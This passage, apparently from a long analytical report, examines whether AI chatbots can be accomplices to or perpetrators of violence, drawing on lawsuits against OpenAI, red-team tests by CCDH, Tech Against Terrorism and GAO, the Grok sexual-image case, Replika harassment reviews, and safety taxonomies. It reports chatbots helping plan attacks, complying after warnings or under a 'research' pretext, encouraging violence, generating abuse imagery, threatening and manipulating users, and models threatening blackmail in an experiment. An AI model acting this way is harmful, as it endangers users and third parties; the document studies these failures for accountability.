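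Both sides agree that OpenAI banned the account and did not tell the police. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, has publicly apologised for not telling them, and the company has since promised to notify the authorities about credible threats, according to Engadget's *OpenAI faces lawsuit from British Columbia over Tumbler Ridge shooting*. OpenAI says it learned of the second account only after the attack. The plaintiffs reply that the company tells banned users how to return, according to Știrile ProTV's *ChatGPT, chemat în judecată de familiile victimelor atacului armat din Canada*, which cites The Guardian.

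By September 2026 there were 37 claims against OpenAI and Altman, according to Global News' *Tumbler Ridge shooting survivors among 30 new plaintiffs suing OpenAI*. British Columbia has also sued, alleging negligence and an unsafe design, and wants the company to pay for a new school. The province's attorney general, Niki Sharma, compared OpenAI to a person who "aids, encourages or conspires" to commit a crime. The families who sued in April accuse the company of complicity in the shooting as well as negligence.

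"Complicity" seems the wrong word for most of what the plaintiffs describe. People generally have no legal duty to protect strangers from someone else's crime, and staying silent does not usually count as aiding it. In *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), the California Supreme Court recognized an exception to the first rule, holding that a psychotherapist whose patient seriously threatens someone must take reasonable care to protect the intended victim. But a therapist who fails to do so is negligent, and nobody would charge them as an accomplice if the patient murdered the victim.

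The comparison with a therapist matters because the plaintiffs filed their suits in California. OpenAI can object that a therapist knows a few dozen patients and is trained to judge how dangerous they are, while ChatGPT has a huge number of users, many of whom are writing crime novels or just venting. If the company reported every violent message, the police would visit a lot of harmless people. That is a good argument against a duty to report whatever software flags, but it is much weaker if, as the plaintiffs say, a human team had already picked out this account and recommended calling the police.

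The failure to warn also fits the four roles badly. The closest role is the enabler, who fails to intervene, but the alleged failure was the company's, not the chatbot's, and OpenAI's flagging software seems to have worked. Jay Edelson, a lawyer for the plaintiffs, says ChatGPT was "helping plan murders", which would make it a facilitator. But the reported allegations include far more detail about the flag than about what ChatGPT wrote to Van Rootselaar, so there is little basis yet for judging whether Edelson is right.

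To convict an accomplice, a prosecutor has to show that the same defendant both helped with the crime and had a guilty mind. Neither case clearly meets that test. ChatGPT may well have helped the FSU gunman, but nobody at OpenAI is known to have read his messages in time. People at OpenAI did know about Van Rootselaar's messages, but they are mainly accused of doing too little.

State governments have also sued OpenAI over what it told the public. Eight state attorneys general sued on 14 October 2026, after Florida did in June, Tech Policy Press reported in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*. They allege that the company presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not, and that the chatbot sometimes assisted suicide and violence or failed to discourage them. OpenAI points to its protections for younger users. The states can describe ChatGPT as a facilitator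 or an enabler without proving that OpenAI was an accomplice, because a company can mislead customers about a product without intending any crime.

### Tests of chatbots' help with attack planning

Lawsuits are a poor guide to how often chatbots help people plan attacks, because conversations not followed by an attack rarely become public. Three organisations published more systematic tests in 2026.

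The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, and CNN tested ten popular chatbots in November and December 2025, collecting 720 responses. Researchers posed as troubled teenagers in 18 scenarios, including school shootings, stabbings and assassinations. Half the scenarios were set in the United States and half in Ireland. The researchers first asked about past violence, then about targets and weapons. Eight of the ten chatbots helped in more than half of their responses, according to Security Management's *For Violent Attackers, AI Chatbots Prove Dangerously Helpful*. Only Anthropic's Claude reliably discouraged the supposed attacker. Gizmodo's *AI Chatbots Are Mostly Helpful When Planning Public Acts of Violence* called the results striking but limited in scope and statistical rigour.

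Most of these chatbots were facilitators that did not encourage anyone. The exception was Character.AI, where users talk to invented characters. The Indian Express' *From school maps to metal shrapnel* reports that Character.AI actively encouraged violence in seven instances and also helped with planning in six of them. In one, it advised a user who said they were "sick of bullies" to beat the bullies up. Whether this makes the chatbot an enabler or an instigator depends on what counts as starting the behaviour. The user brought up the bullies, but the chatbot seems to have been the first to suggest beating them, so "instigator" is probably right. "Enabler" fits better in the scenarios where the researchers had already hinted at an attack.

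Encouragement can also be hard to recognise. DeepSeek's chatbot ended a conversation about choosing a rifle with the words "Happy (and safe) shooting!" This would be chilling from a human adviser who had followed the conversation, but the chatbot may only have been using the same kind of cheerful ending it would give a deer hunter. The words are therefore weak evidence that the chatbot favoured the attack. Their effect on a lonely teenager could be the same either way, which is a reason to fix the chatbot.

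Tech Against Terrorism, a non-profit based in London, ran a larger test, putting almost 2,500 prompts to 27 models, one question at a time with no follow-ups. Its *AI TERRORISM BLIND SPOT* (2026) reports that the models refused completely in 57% of responses, while around a third gave a would-be attacker usable help beyond what a web search easily finds. In 15% of responses, the model began by refusing or warning and then supplied the content anyway. This is perhaps the closest thing in these tests to a knowing accomplice, since a person who said "this is for a bomb and I shouldn't tell you" before telling would have given prosecutors strong evidence that they knew what the help was for. But a model's warning may be a habit from training that has little to do with whether it goes on to answer.

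The researchers also varied the stated purpose of a request while keeping its technical content the same. The models complied 17% of the time when the purpose was openly harmful and 42% of the time when the user claimed to be doing research. Tech Against Terrorism rightly treats the increase as a flaw in the safeguards. But a human chemist whom a terrorist tricks in this way is a dupe, not an accomplice. The 17% matters more to the question of complicity, because in those cases the user had stated the harmful purpose.

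The 17% average probably overstates how willing the chatbots that most people use are to help an avowed attacker. Of the 27 models, 23 were open-weight, meaning that anyone can download and run them, and two were versions whose safety training someone had deliberately removed. Those two complied with 89% and 100% of requests. If every model received the same prompts, they alone could account for about seven of the 17 percentage points. However, the chatbots that most people use might well comply more often in longer conversations.

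*Artificial Intelligence*, a November 2026 report by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, describes covert tests of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok that spring. Investigators used two of the chatbots to plan a mass-casualty attack and two to plan an attack on the electricity grid. All four sometimes refused requests or removed information. The investigators persisted, got round these safeguards and obtained usable information from each chatbot in under 12 hours, according to MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* (2026). GAO judged the resulting plans "largely viable".

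The investigators had put the plans together themselves from the chatbots' answers, outside sources and their own experience. OpenAI complained that GAO did not consistently separate the chatbots' contributions from the rest. IBTimes UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks* (2026) reports that OpenAI also reran the requests behind 325 responses on its newer GPT-6 Astra model, which refused more often and offered more safe alternatives. GAO agreed that it had run too few trials to compare the chatbots. Its tests show that a skilled and determined person could turn all four into facilitators. They show less about how the chatbots would have responded to someone like Ikner, who by all accounts was not a professional investigator trying to defeat safeguards.

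### Chatbots and search engines

In the GAO case, Anthropic asked whether the chatbots had given the investigators any advantage over ordinary internet searches. GAO agreed that a controlled comparison would be useful but said measuring any gain in speed was outside its remit. OpenAI's defence in the FSU case rests on a similar comparison. If ChatGPT only gave Ikner information that a search engine would have given him, it seems unfair to call ChatGPT an accomplice but not the search engine.

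Edelson rejects the comparison with a search engine in the Tumbler Ridge case, saying that Van Rootselaar was not just typing a question about guns into Google. The two do usually work differently. A traditional search engine lists pages that other people wrote and leaves the user to read them and fit them together. A chatbot writes an answer to the user's question, takes account of what they said earlier and can improve a plan on request. In these respects it is closer to a human adviser. But the difference matters only if the user took advantage of it, and someone who asks a chatbot a single factual question is using it as a search engine.

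*Guardrails Under Test* (2026), an article about the Tech Against Terrorism benchmark, tries to estimate "uplift", the margin between what a person could assemble from ordinary public sources and what the model gives them. The researchers ran equivalent web searches automatically, gathered what a competent person would find in a comparable time, and graded the model's answer against that. On explosives and on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, 15 of the 27 models went beyond the public information at least once. That is a low bar for a model that answered dozens of prompts, but it shows that chatbots sometimes provide more than a person would find by searching the web.

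The article also argues that comparing chatbots with search engines focuses on the wrong kind of help, because it assumes that one decisive fact turns a harmless person into a dangerous one. For someone who is radicalising alone, a chatbot may matter more because it takes the project seriously, helps to justify it and removes some doubts, as a bad friend can and a search engine cannot. If this is right, the enabler may be more dangerous than the facilitator, although prosecutors and testers have concentrated on the facilitator. The argument is plausible, but the benchmark provides no evidence for it, because each test consisted of a single question and answer.

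Real cases don't yet settle whether a chatbot can be an accomplice either. Tech Against Terrorism counts more than 30 public cases in which AI acted as an "operational assistant" in terrorism or mass violence, linked to more than 70 deaths. A link does not show that, without the AI, the attack would have failed or anyone would have lived. It also doesn't show whether the helper was guilty, as the librarian and the shopkeeper illustrate. Kevin Walsh, who directs technology audits at GAO, is more cautious. He told Cybernews, in *Government investigators got four AI chatbots to plan terror attacks in hours*, that "this isn't AI coming for us", and that AI makes it easier for people to do terrible things to each other. On his description, the chatbot is a dangerous tool, and calling it an accomplice adds nothing.

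American prosecutors are asking for safeguards that would make chatbots more like responsible advisers than tools. ABC News' *Prosecutors want safeguards to stop AI chatbots from encouraging gun violence* (2026) reports that 21 of them wrote to OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and other companies on 3 December 2026. They want a chatbot to enter a "crisis protocol" when a user shows an interest in guns and violent or suicidal intent, and to stay in it even if the user claims to be role-playing. They also want people to review high-risk conversations about guns and refer serious threats to the police or mental health teams. They complain that OpenAI has no mandatory policy of alerting the police, despite its promise after Tumbler Ridge.

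Human review would also change the legal position. A company whose staff had read a user's plans could no longer say, as OpenAI does about the FSU shooting, that it could not have known. If it kept answering that user's questions, a prosecutor would have evidence that it both knew of the plans and helped the user, a combination that both present cases seem to lack.

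## The view that threats, abuse and sexual images are violence

Many lawmakers, UN agencies and researchers on abuse use the word "violence" for some acts that involve no physical contact. For example, they call it violence when a man uses an AI tool to make a fake naked picture of a colleague and posts it where the whole office will see it, even if she was asleep at the time. There is less agreement about this case than about the Florida shooting, which everyone in the dispute over ChatGPT and the shooting agrees was violent.

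People who hold this view argue that acts are violent because of the fear and violation they cause, and that physical force is only one way of causing them. Almost everyone would call a knifepoint robbery violent, even if the robber never cuts the victim and she loses only her purse. A former partner who messages her every night to say where she parked that day may frighten her more, and for much longer. On this view, the messages can also be violent, since the robbery was violent without injuring her.

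Fear and violation need separate arguments, though. The woman with the purse was afraid of being stabbed, so her case depends on physical force even though nobody used any. Someone who holds the narrow definition can include threats of this kind with little change, as the American statutes on violent crime do. The colleague in the fake picture may not expect anyone to attack her. She objects that a man used her body, or what everyone will take for her body, for a sexual purpose she never agreed to. Secretly filming someone in a changing room is similar, and most people would call it a serious violation, but fewer would call it violent.

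### The EU Directive and UN usage

The European Union defines violence against women broadly. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on combating violence against women and domestic violence* (Directive 2024/1385, 2024) covers acts of gender-based violence that cause or are likely to cause "physical, sexual, psychological or economic harm or suffering". It also counts threats of such acts as violence. Věra Jourová, then a vice-president of the European Commission, said "Online violence is real violence", according to EUbusiness. Member states have until 14 June 2027 to write the directive's rules into national law.

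The Directive requires them to make several kinds of online conduct criminal:

| Offence | What the offender does | Likely effect required |
|---|---|---|
| Sharing intimate or manipulated material | Publishes intimate images without consent, or makes and then publishes a fake showing someone in "sexually explicit activities" | Serious harm |
| Threatening to share such material | Makes the threat in order to coerce someone | None stated |
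| Cyber stalking | Repeatedly or continuously tracks or monitors someone | Serious harm |
| Cyber harassment by threats | Repeatedly or continuously threatens someone with crimes | Serious fear for their own safety or that of dependants |
| Cyber harassment by a group | Joins others in publicly threatening or insulting someone | Serious psychological harm |
| Unsolicited genital images | Sends someone a picture of genitals | Serious psychological harm |
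| Publishing personal data | Does so to incite others to cause someone physical or serious psychological harm | None stated |
| Cyber incitement | Publicly incites violence or hatred against a group defined by gender | None stated |

None of these offences requires physical contact, but each requires an offender who acted intentionally. They are therefore much narrower than both the definition and Galtung's concept of violence. A single cruel message may cause psychological suffering without being a crime under the Directive, though states may pass stricter laws.

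The word "violence" has practical consequences here, which it mostly lacked in the Dutch benefits scandal. The Directive's rules on protection and support apply to victims of the offences it defines, whatever their gender. For example, victims must be able to report these online crimes online, which may help a woman shown in a published fake more than winning an argument about definitions would.

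UN agencies use a wider term, technology-facilitated violence, which generally means harassment, abuse or assault that a person commits through a digital system. In 2022, an expert group convened by UN Women, the UN's agency for gender equality, proposed defining it as any act that someone commits, assists, aggravates or amplifies with digital tools and that is likely to result in physical, sexual, psychological, social, political or economic harm, or another infringement of rights and freedoms. The last part is so broad that, read literally, it is open to Coady's objection that a word for every violation of rights no longer distinguishes violence from other violations.

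In *Sociotechnical Harms of Algorithmic Systems*, Shelby, Rismani and colleagues (2023) included the term in a classification of algorithmic harms based on 172 articles and frameworks. They apply it when a system's features let someone use the system to harass or do violence to another person, and they include non-consensual sexual images made with generative AI. In one of their examples, a controlling partner kept turning up wherever a woman was after she left the relationship. When her car's air conditioning went off, she thought it was broken, until customer support helped her discover that a second person was connected to the car's app.

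In that example, the former partner is the abuser and uses the car as a means. Most technology-facilitated violence is also committed by a person using technology, so someone who thinks that only people can be violent could accept the whole category as violence. They would only have to give up the requirement of physical force.

### The images made with Grok

The largest recent case began in late 2025, when users of X, Elon Musk's social media platform, found that its chatbot Grok would undress people in photographs on request, including children. Vergnolle (2026) writes in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* that users had Grok depict children in sexualised positions and sometimes suffering physical harm. She cites an estimate of at least 23,000 child sexual abuse images from the Center for Countering Digital Hate, which also tested whether chatbots would help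 plan attacks.

Paul Bouchaud of the research group AI Forensics studied images from 50,000 posts mentioning Grok between 25 December and 1 January. He found that 53% showed people in "minimal attire", and 81% of those people appeared to be women, according to Computer Weekly's *Ofcom begins investigation of explicit image generation on Grok*. An AI model classified 2% of the images as showing someone who looked 18 or younger. Some users may have asked for pictures of themselves or of people who don't exist, so the 53% doesn't measure abuse. But the share of women suggests that gender influenced what users asked for.

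The UK regulator, Ofcom, asked X for an explanation on 5 January 2026 and opened a formal investigation a week later. Ofcom wanted to know whether X had assessed the risks to people in the UK, taken steps to stop them from seeing illegal images and removed such images quickly (Mann, 2026, *Ofcom investigates X over Grok deepfakes*). The maximum fine is £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. Three days after the investigation opened, X said it had stopped the Grok account from making intimate images of people. Ofcom welcomed this but kept investigating (Ofcom, 2026).

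On 14 October Ofcom narrowed its investigation of X to the company's duties on illegal content and complaints, Digital Policy Alert reports. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) still listed the investigation as open that day, but The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026) reports that it had reached the decision phase. The same article cites a Reuters finding that Grok still made sexualised images of people after being told they did not consent. Ofcom has also warned that current law limits what it can do about chatbots that are not part of a platform like X, according to Digital Watch's *Ofcom expands scrutiny of X over Grok deepfake concerns*.

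The European Commission ordered X to keep its internal documents on Grok until the end of 2026, according to The Decoder's *UK regulator investigates X over Grok AI's role in generating sexualized deepfakes*. The Commission had not reached a decision in its own investigation by 3 December. Vergnolle points out that X had never assessed Grok in its reports on the risks of its service, and she asks whether Europe needs new rules on AI or should enforce those it has.

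On 2 December 2026, a ban on AI systems that generate non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material took effect under the EU's AI Act, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover. Henna Virkkunen, the European Commission's executive vice-president for technology, calls fake nudes made without consent "a form of gender-based violence" in the Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply*. The ban also covers people who use the tools for this purpose, but companies can still offer image generators with adequate safeguards, according to The Journal's *EU ban on AI apps that can generate fake nude images*. Roberta Metsola, president of the European Parliament, told members in October that deepfake pornography sites had targeted 60 of them, according to The Brussels Times' *European Parliament pressures EU states to enforce ban on 'nudifier' apps*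 (2026).

The Directive covers fewer of the Grok images than the speeches suggest. Its offence on fakes covers only those that show someone in sexually explicit activities, and an image of a woman standing in a bikini that Grok has put on her doesn't show that. A user who makes a fake and keeps it to himself also commits no offence under the Directive, because he hasn't published it. The AI Act's ban is broader, since it includes fakes that show someone's intimate parts and doesn't depend on publication, but it may not cover the bikini images either.

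Users may also intend less harm than they cause. In the European Parliament's *AI Act*, Michael McNamara, who helped lead its work on the ban, says the apps affect women "with the purpose of humiliating, degrading and objectifying them". Some users surely had that purpose, but others probably thought it was funny and gave no thought to the woman. A broad definition can still cover them because they meant to make and post the picture, just as WHO's covers a parent who shakes a baby without wanting to injure it.

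One can accept all of this without calling Grok violent. Grok did more than a camera does, since it made the picture and its own account could then post it publicly. In the scheme of four roles, it was a facilitator. But the user who picked the woman and asked for the picture is to blame, and so is X, which decided which requests Grok would refuse.

### Harassment by the chatbot itself

A companion chatbot that makes sexual advances to its own user does not fit Shelby and colleagues' definition of technology-facilitated violence, because nobody is using the system to harass the user. The closest match in their classification is emotional manipulation by an algorithm's design, which they list under harm to health and well-being.

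Namvarpour, Pauwels and Razi (2025), in *AI-induced Sexual Harassment*, looked for such cases in reviews of Replika, the companion app that Zhang and colleagues also studied. They collected 154,315 English-language reviews from the US Google Play Store, written between September 2017 and October 2023. They dropped very short and very long reviews and kept only those that software classed as negative, which left 35,105. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 flagged 1,040 of these as complaints of sexual harassment. Two people read the flagged reviews and rejected 240, leaving 800.

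In 177 of the 800 reviews, users complained that the chatbot kept making advances after they had objected. In another 106, users said it sent unwanted photographs or asked for photographs. Some users had paid for a setting that made Replika their brother or mentor, and it flirted with them anyway. Twenty-one reviewers said they were children. The largest group, 317 reviews, was too vague to show what had happened.

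Some reviews describe fear as well as disgust. One person reported panic attacks and sleepless nights because the chatbot had said it would chase them. Another wrote that the chatbot claimed to have recorded a video of them during their chat and planned to send it to them later. The researchers think the model probably made up such claims, but the users couldn't easily know that.

These reviews are good evidence that something was wrong with Replika. Hundreds of people described similar behaviour over several years, and most had no obvious reason to invent it. The timing also suggests that the company's choices contributed. Complaints rose when Replika's avatars began sending selfies in September 2022, peaked around December, when the app added erotic selfies of male avatars, and fell after the company restricted sexual role-play in early 2023. Press coverage can't easily explain the peak,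 which came just before journalists began covering the story.

The reviews cannot show how many users Replika harassed. The 800 are 2.3% of the negative reviews and about 0.5% of all those collected, and in the worst month such complaints made up just under 3% of reviews. Angry users are more likely than contented ones to write a review, which raises the figure, but other users put up with the harassment or deleted the app without reviewing it, which lowers it. GPT-3.5 had agreed well with human readers on a trial set of 500, but it may have missed some complaints, since nobody checked the reviews it did not flag.

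Drexel University's *What Happens When a Companion Chatbot Crosses the Line?* reports that "22% of users" experienced persistent disregard for their boundaries, but the 22% is a share of the 800 complaints, not of users. The Google Play reviews also leave out the conversations, so readers can't check what the user said first. The reviews end in October 2023, so they are as poor a guide to current companion chatbots as Zhang and colleagues' excerpts.

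Newer evidence of manipulation, rather than sexual harassment, suggests that some companion apps still pressure their users. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025), Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School and colleagues examined 1,200 farewells across six popular apps. In more than a third, the chatbot used guilt, curiosity or another tactic to try to keep the user talking, and in some it pretended to physically hold them back. Few people would call one such goodbye violent, but the same behaviour every night from a human partner would start to look like control.

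Namvarpour and colleagues use the word "harassment" rather than "violence", and their definition doesn't mention intention. Unwanted sexual behaviour by an AI system counts as harassment if it creates a hostile environment, crosses the user's boundaries or causes distress. They accept that human harassers often mean to intimidate, whereas a chatbot's behaviour comes from its training data and design, and they hold the developers responsible.

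In 93 reviews, users described flirting or sexual offers that led to a request for money, and some received a blurred nude with an invitation to pay to see it. If the company designed this, a person intended the conduct and the chatbot only delivered an unpleasant advertisement. A man who sent strangers pictures of his genitals might commit one of the Directive's offences. It is doubtful that a company does anything comparable by sending blurred nudes of a cartoonish avatar, but the people responsible could be asked about it.

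### Concept creep

Critics of the broad definition can say that it is part of a wider change in language. In *Concept Creep* (2016), the psychologist Nick Haslam argued that psychology's concepts of harm have been expanding for decades, "horizontally" to new kinds of case and "vertically" to milder ones. His examples were abuse, bullying, trauma, mental disorder, addiction and prejudice. Bullying once meant repeated and intentional aggression by a stronger child against a weaker one. Researchers later applied the word to adults at work and to messages online, and some relaxed the requirements of repetition and intention.

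Violence fits the pattern Haslam described, though it was not one of his six examples. Counting a fake picture as violence extends the word horizontally, and counting one unwanted flirtation would extend it vertically. Haslam worried that such changes can make ordinary experience seem like illness and encourage people to see themselves as helpless victims. But he did not think every expansion was a mistake. The broader idea of abuse, for instance, made it easier to recognise cruelty that is not physical.

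This is a good reason to be careful with the word, but it doesn't show that any particular use is wrong. The vertical kind, which extends the word to milder cases, seems to be the greater danger here. A campaign of threats that drives a woman out of her home is a new sort of case but not a mild one, while a single clumsy advance from a chatbot is both new and mild.

### The 2017 dispute over speech as violence

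The psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett made a biological argument for the broad definition in *When Is Speech Violence?* (2017), an essay in The New York Times. She wrote that words can cause stress and that prolonged stress can damage the body, including the brain, so some speech can be a form of violence. She was concerned with prolonged abuse, such as constant bullying, and not with all offensive speech. She wrote that a short burst of stress does little harm, and she thought students should hear scholarly arguments they found repugnant.

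Jonathan Haidt, a social psychologist, and Greg Lukianoff, who runs a free-speech organisation, replied the same month in *Why It's a Bad Idea to Tell Students Words Are Violence*, in The Atlantic. They accepted that words can cause stress and that stress can cause physical harm, but argued that this shows only that words can cause harm, not that they are violence. In their later book, *The Coddling of the American Mind* (2018), they pointed out that breaking up with a girlfriend or setting a lot of homework can also cause stress, and neither is violent. They also feared that students who learned to think of speech as violence would become more anxious and would find it easier to justify responding to speech with physical violence.

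Haidt and Lukianoff are right that long-lasting harm is not enough to make an act violent, or every difficult divorce would be violent. But their reply is a much weaker objection to the EU's position, which doesn't rest on harm alone. A man who posts a fake nude of his colleague deliberately does something to her without her consent, unlike a teacher who sets homework. Their examples also have little bearing on threats. The dispute was mainly about campus speakers, and American free-speech law does not protect serious threats of violence.

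### A chatbot that threatens its user

One Replika user lost sleep because a chatbot had said it would chase them. On Barrett's view, whether this counts as violence should depend on how long it went on. A single bizarre message would be unpleasant but not violent, while months of threats from a companion the user relied on every day could well count, since that is the kind of lasting stress she described. Such threats could be worse than a campus lecture, which is over in an hour, though the user could at least delete the app.

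Haidt and Lukianoff could accept the user's whole account, including the panic attacks, and conclude that the chatbot had done harm without doing violence. They could add that telling the user the program can't chase anyone would be kinder than telling them they have survived a violent attack. That seems to be good advice. Their worry that people will respond to words with physical violence matters less here, because there is no person to attack.

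If violence is defined purely by the victim's fear and violation, the chatbot's behaviour was violent even though its threat was empty. A person's empty threat can also be violent. A robber with a toy gun is violent if the cashier thinks the gun is real. But the robber wants the cashier to be afraid. A horror film can keep someone awake for a week without anyone thinking the film attacked them. If the chatbot was only producing a likely next line, it was more like the film, except that a film doesn't address its viewer by name or answer when asked to stop.

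So fear alone doesn't distinguish the robber from the film. Defenders of the broad view need another criterion, such as an aim to frighten or a person who let the threats continue after users complained. In Replika's case, it is easier to look for such a person than for an aim to frighten.

The comparison with a film gets weaker as chatbots become agents. Replika could not chase anyone, and its claim to have a video was probably false. But an AI agent with access to a user's email and photographs could carry out a threat to send them to others, so the user would have good reason to be afraid. Models in Anthropic's blackmail experiment made this kind of threat.

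## How safety frameworks classify violence

AI companies and standards bodies have to decide which outputs to test for and which to block without waiting for agreement about what violence is. To do this, their safety frameworks group harmful outputs and uses into hazard categories. Most frameworks mention violence, but they usually classify an output by what it depicts, encourages or helps someone do, and leave open whether the model that produced it was violent.

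This is a reasonable choice for people who build filters, because they don't need a theory of what an agent is to stop a chatbot from explaining how to ambush a neighbour. It causes problems only when people read too much into the results, for instance by treating a chatbot's score for "violent crimes" as a measure of how violent the chatbot is.

### The AILuminate benchmark

AILuminate is a standard test for chatbots from MLCommons, a non-profit association of companies and academics. *AILUMINATE* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) describes version 1.0, which has 12 hazard categories. Four concern crime and abuse: violent crimes, nonviolent crimes, sex-related crimes and the sexual exploitation of children. The other eight are hate, privacy, defamation, intellectual property, suicide and self-harm, weapons that kill indiscriminately, sexual content and specialised advice. The test has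 24,000 prompts, half for developers to practise on and half for official grading, with 1,000 per category in each half.

Every prompt is written as if by a malicious or vulnerable user. Some ask outright for something harmful, and others offer an excuse, such as being an AI safety researcher. The chatbot answers once, in English, and a panel of AI models judges whether the answer broke the rules. MLCommons keeps secret which models are on the panel so that developers can't use the same judges to get a perfect score for a chatbot that isn't perfectly safe.

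An answer breaks the rule on violent crimes if it would "enable, encourage, or endorse" one. Examples include terrorism, genocide, murder, assault, kidnapping, child abuse and cruelty to animals. An answer may still describe such crimes or give information about them, so a chatbot can explain how the Rwandan genocide happened. Characters in a story may also say things that the chatbot may not say in its own voice.

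The category therefore covers crimes that somebody else might commit. Of the four roles a chatbot can play in harm, it includes facilitator, enabler and instigator, but not perpetrator. Ghosh and colleagues write that the taxonomy applies to hazardous content and "was not developed for assessing the risk of actual harm". A chatbot that encourages an attack breaks the rule even if nobody would ever carry it out.

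AILuminate's guidance for judging answers allows a chatbot to give generic, easily available information, as a search engine may, unless the user shows malicious intent. Under the guidance, a chatbot that combines available facts into a plan of action goes beyond common knowledge, even if the user seems harmless. By this standard, OpenAI's defence in the Florida State University case, that the facts were public, works for one innocent-looking question but not if the gunman's other messages showed why he wanted the facts. AILuminate's tests could not have detected this problem, because each test consists of one prompt and one answer.

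### Where arson, robbery, threats and rape belong

AILuminate classifies some acts as nonviolent that other definitions count as violence. It puts threats, intimidation, psychological abuse and arson under "nonviolent crimes", together with fraud and hacking. WHO's definition and the EU's directive on violence against women both count threats as violence, and Finlay counts burning an empty car as violence because the damage is destructive. Under AILuminate, advice on burning down an empty house would be nonviolent, but the same advice about a house with a family inside would presumably be violent, because it would help with murder.

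Sexual assault is in a category separate from violent crimes, along with sex trafficking, verbal harassment and sharing intimate images without consent. Ghosh and colleagues don't suggest that rape is nonviolent, and testers may want to see those results on their own. But a reader who takes the violent crimes score as the score for all violence will overlook rape.

AILuminate also groups crimes into physical and nonphysical hazards, which adds to the confusion. It calls sex-related crimes a physical hazard, although someone can commit one by sharing a picture, without touching anyone. It calls nonviolent crimes a nonphysical hazard, unlikely to cause physical harm, although these include arson and the illegal manufacture of guns. This confusion matters little to a developer who runs the whole test, since every one of these answers counts against the chatbot in some category, but it does matter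 to anyone who quotes the result for a single category.

Meta adopted most of this scheme for Llama Guard 4, a model that checks messages to and from a chatbot. Meta's *Llama Guard 4 12B* traces the categories to the MLCommons taxonomy and adds one for abuse of tools that run code. The full wording, in Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats*, differs slightly from AILuminate's. For example, Meta classifies a message as unsafe if it "enables, encourages, or excuses" a violent crime, while AILuminate uses "endorse" instead of "excuses".

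Llama Guard lists robbery as a non-violent crime, although robbery usually means taking something from a person by force or the threat of force, which distinguishes it from theft. This looks more like a drafting mistake than a view about violence. Threats aren't given as an example of either violent or non-violent crimes, so it is hard to predict how the model would classify one. Developers can also rewrite the categories, so two companies that report Llama Guard results for violent crimes may be using different definitions.

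### Depiction, threat, incitement and assistance

People can use words about a stabbing in at least four ways. Describing one in a crime novel is depiction. Sending a neighbour a note that says he will be stabbed is a threat. Telling a friend that the neighbour deserves it, and that tonight would be a good time, is incitement. Giving the friend directions to the neighbour's back door, knowing what the friend wants to do there, is assistance. The directions could get the neighbour killed even though they contain no violent words. The novel may upset a reader, but it puts nobody in danger.

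OpenAI has a free moderation tool that developers use to check text and images. *Moderation* lists the tool's 13 categories, several of which involve violence. "Violence" covers content that depicts death, violence or physical injury, with a subcategory for graphic detail. Threats come under "harassment/threatening", or under "hate/threatening" if they target a group because of its race, religion or a similar characteristic. Advice on committing a crime comes under "illicit", or under "illicit/violent" if it also refers to violence or to getting a weapon. Incitement to violence has no category of its own and probably falls under one of the others, depending on the wording.

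The category named "violence" is the one least connected to harming anyone. OpenAI's example is a frame from a war film, which scores about 0.86 out of 1. A news report of a car crash would presumably score high too, since the category covers physical injury whether or not anyone caused it on purpose. A refusal can also be flagged if it discusses the harmful request. OpenAI tells developers to treat the scores as signals and not to block everything the tool flags, and the same caution applies to counting violent outputs.

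The tool also seems better at finding depictions than threats. OpenAI's *Omni moderation information for developers* reports its performance on text using a measure that rewards finding the right items without false alarms, where 1 is perfect. The tool scored 0.875 for violence, 0.725 for violent instructions and 0.637 for threatening harassment. These scores depend partly on how common each kind of content was in the test, so the gaps may exaggerate the difference. The tool checks images for violence but not for threats or instructions, so a photograph of a handwritten death threat, sent without text, would score zero for threats.

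OpenAI evidently uses labels besides these. The plaintiffs in the Tumbler Ridge cases say OpenAI's system flagged the shooter's account for "gun violence activity and attack planning", which is not among the 13 public categories.

The US standards agency NIST groups violence with other harms in its voluntary guidance on generative AI. *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024) has a single risk called "Dangerous, Violent, or Hateful Content", which covers violent, inciting, radicalizing and threatening content, as well as recommendations to harm oneself or break the law. This grouping is adequate for a company that wants a checklist of risks, but it is almost useless for counting violent content, because it puts a tip on shoplifting in the same category as a death threat. The framework lists intimate images made without consent and help with chemical or biological weapons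 under other risks.

Safety frameworks usually give depictions of violence the least weight, with some exceptions. AILuminate allows a chatbot to describe a murder but not the sexual abuse of a child, presumably because a description of such abuse can itself be abusive material, however it is used.

### Usage policies

AI companies also publish rules about what people may do with their models. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, forbid threats and harassment, sexual violence, "terrorism or violence", and the development or use of weapons, each on a separate line. Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) forbids content that facilitates violence or the incitement of violence. The ban on facilitating incitement would cover a speech written for someone else to read to a mob. Google lists terrorism, harassment and intimate images separately.

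Anthropic's *Usage Policy* has the broadest wording, forbidding users from facilitating or promoting violence or intimidation against people, animals or property. Burning down an empty warehouse therefore seems to count as violence under this policy, although AILuminate and Llama Guard both classify arson as a nonviolent crime. A separate section of the policy, on cruel and abusive conduct, covers non-consensual intimate images and the glorification of graphic violence.

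In an earlier policy, Anthropic put threatening, encouraging and describing violence under the same heading as giving instructions for it. If the company counted breaches by heading, its figure for violence could have fallen after the policy changed, even if users behaved the same way.

The part on cruel conduct also forbids "sustained and needless abusive or cruel behavior toward our models". So the policy recognizes that a model can be the target of abuse, while its rules on violence cover only what users do. This is consistent, because the policy is a contract with users, whose accounts the company can close. A company has no use for a contract with its own model, so usage policies are weak evidence of what it thinks violence is.

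Anthropic's and OpenAI's rules fit the view that only people can be violent. Anthropic makes users responsible for the agents they build or deploy, including what those agents do through browsers and other tools. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* promises action against people who seem to be using its tools to plan or carry out violence. These rules resemble Jonathan Hall's principle that the computer is not in the dock.

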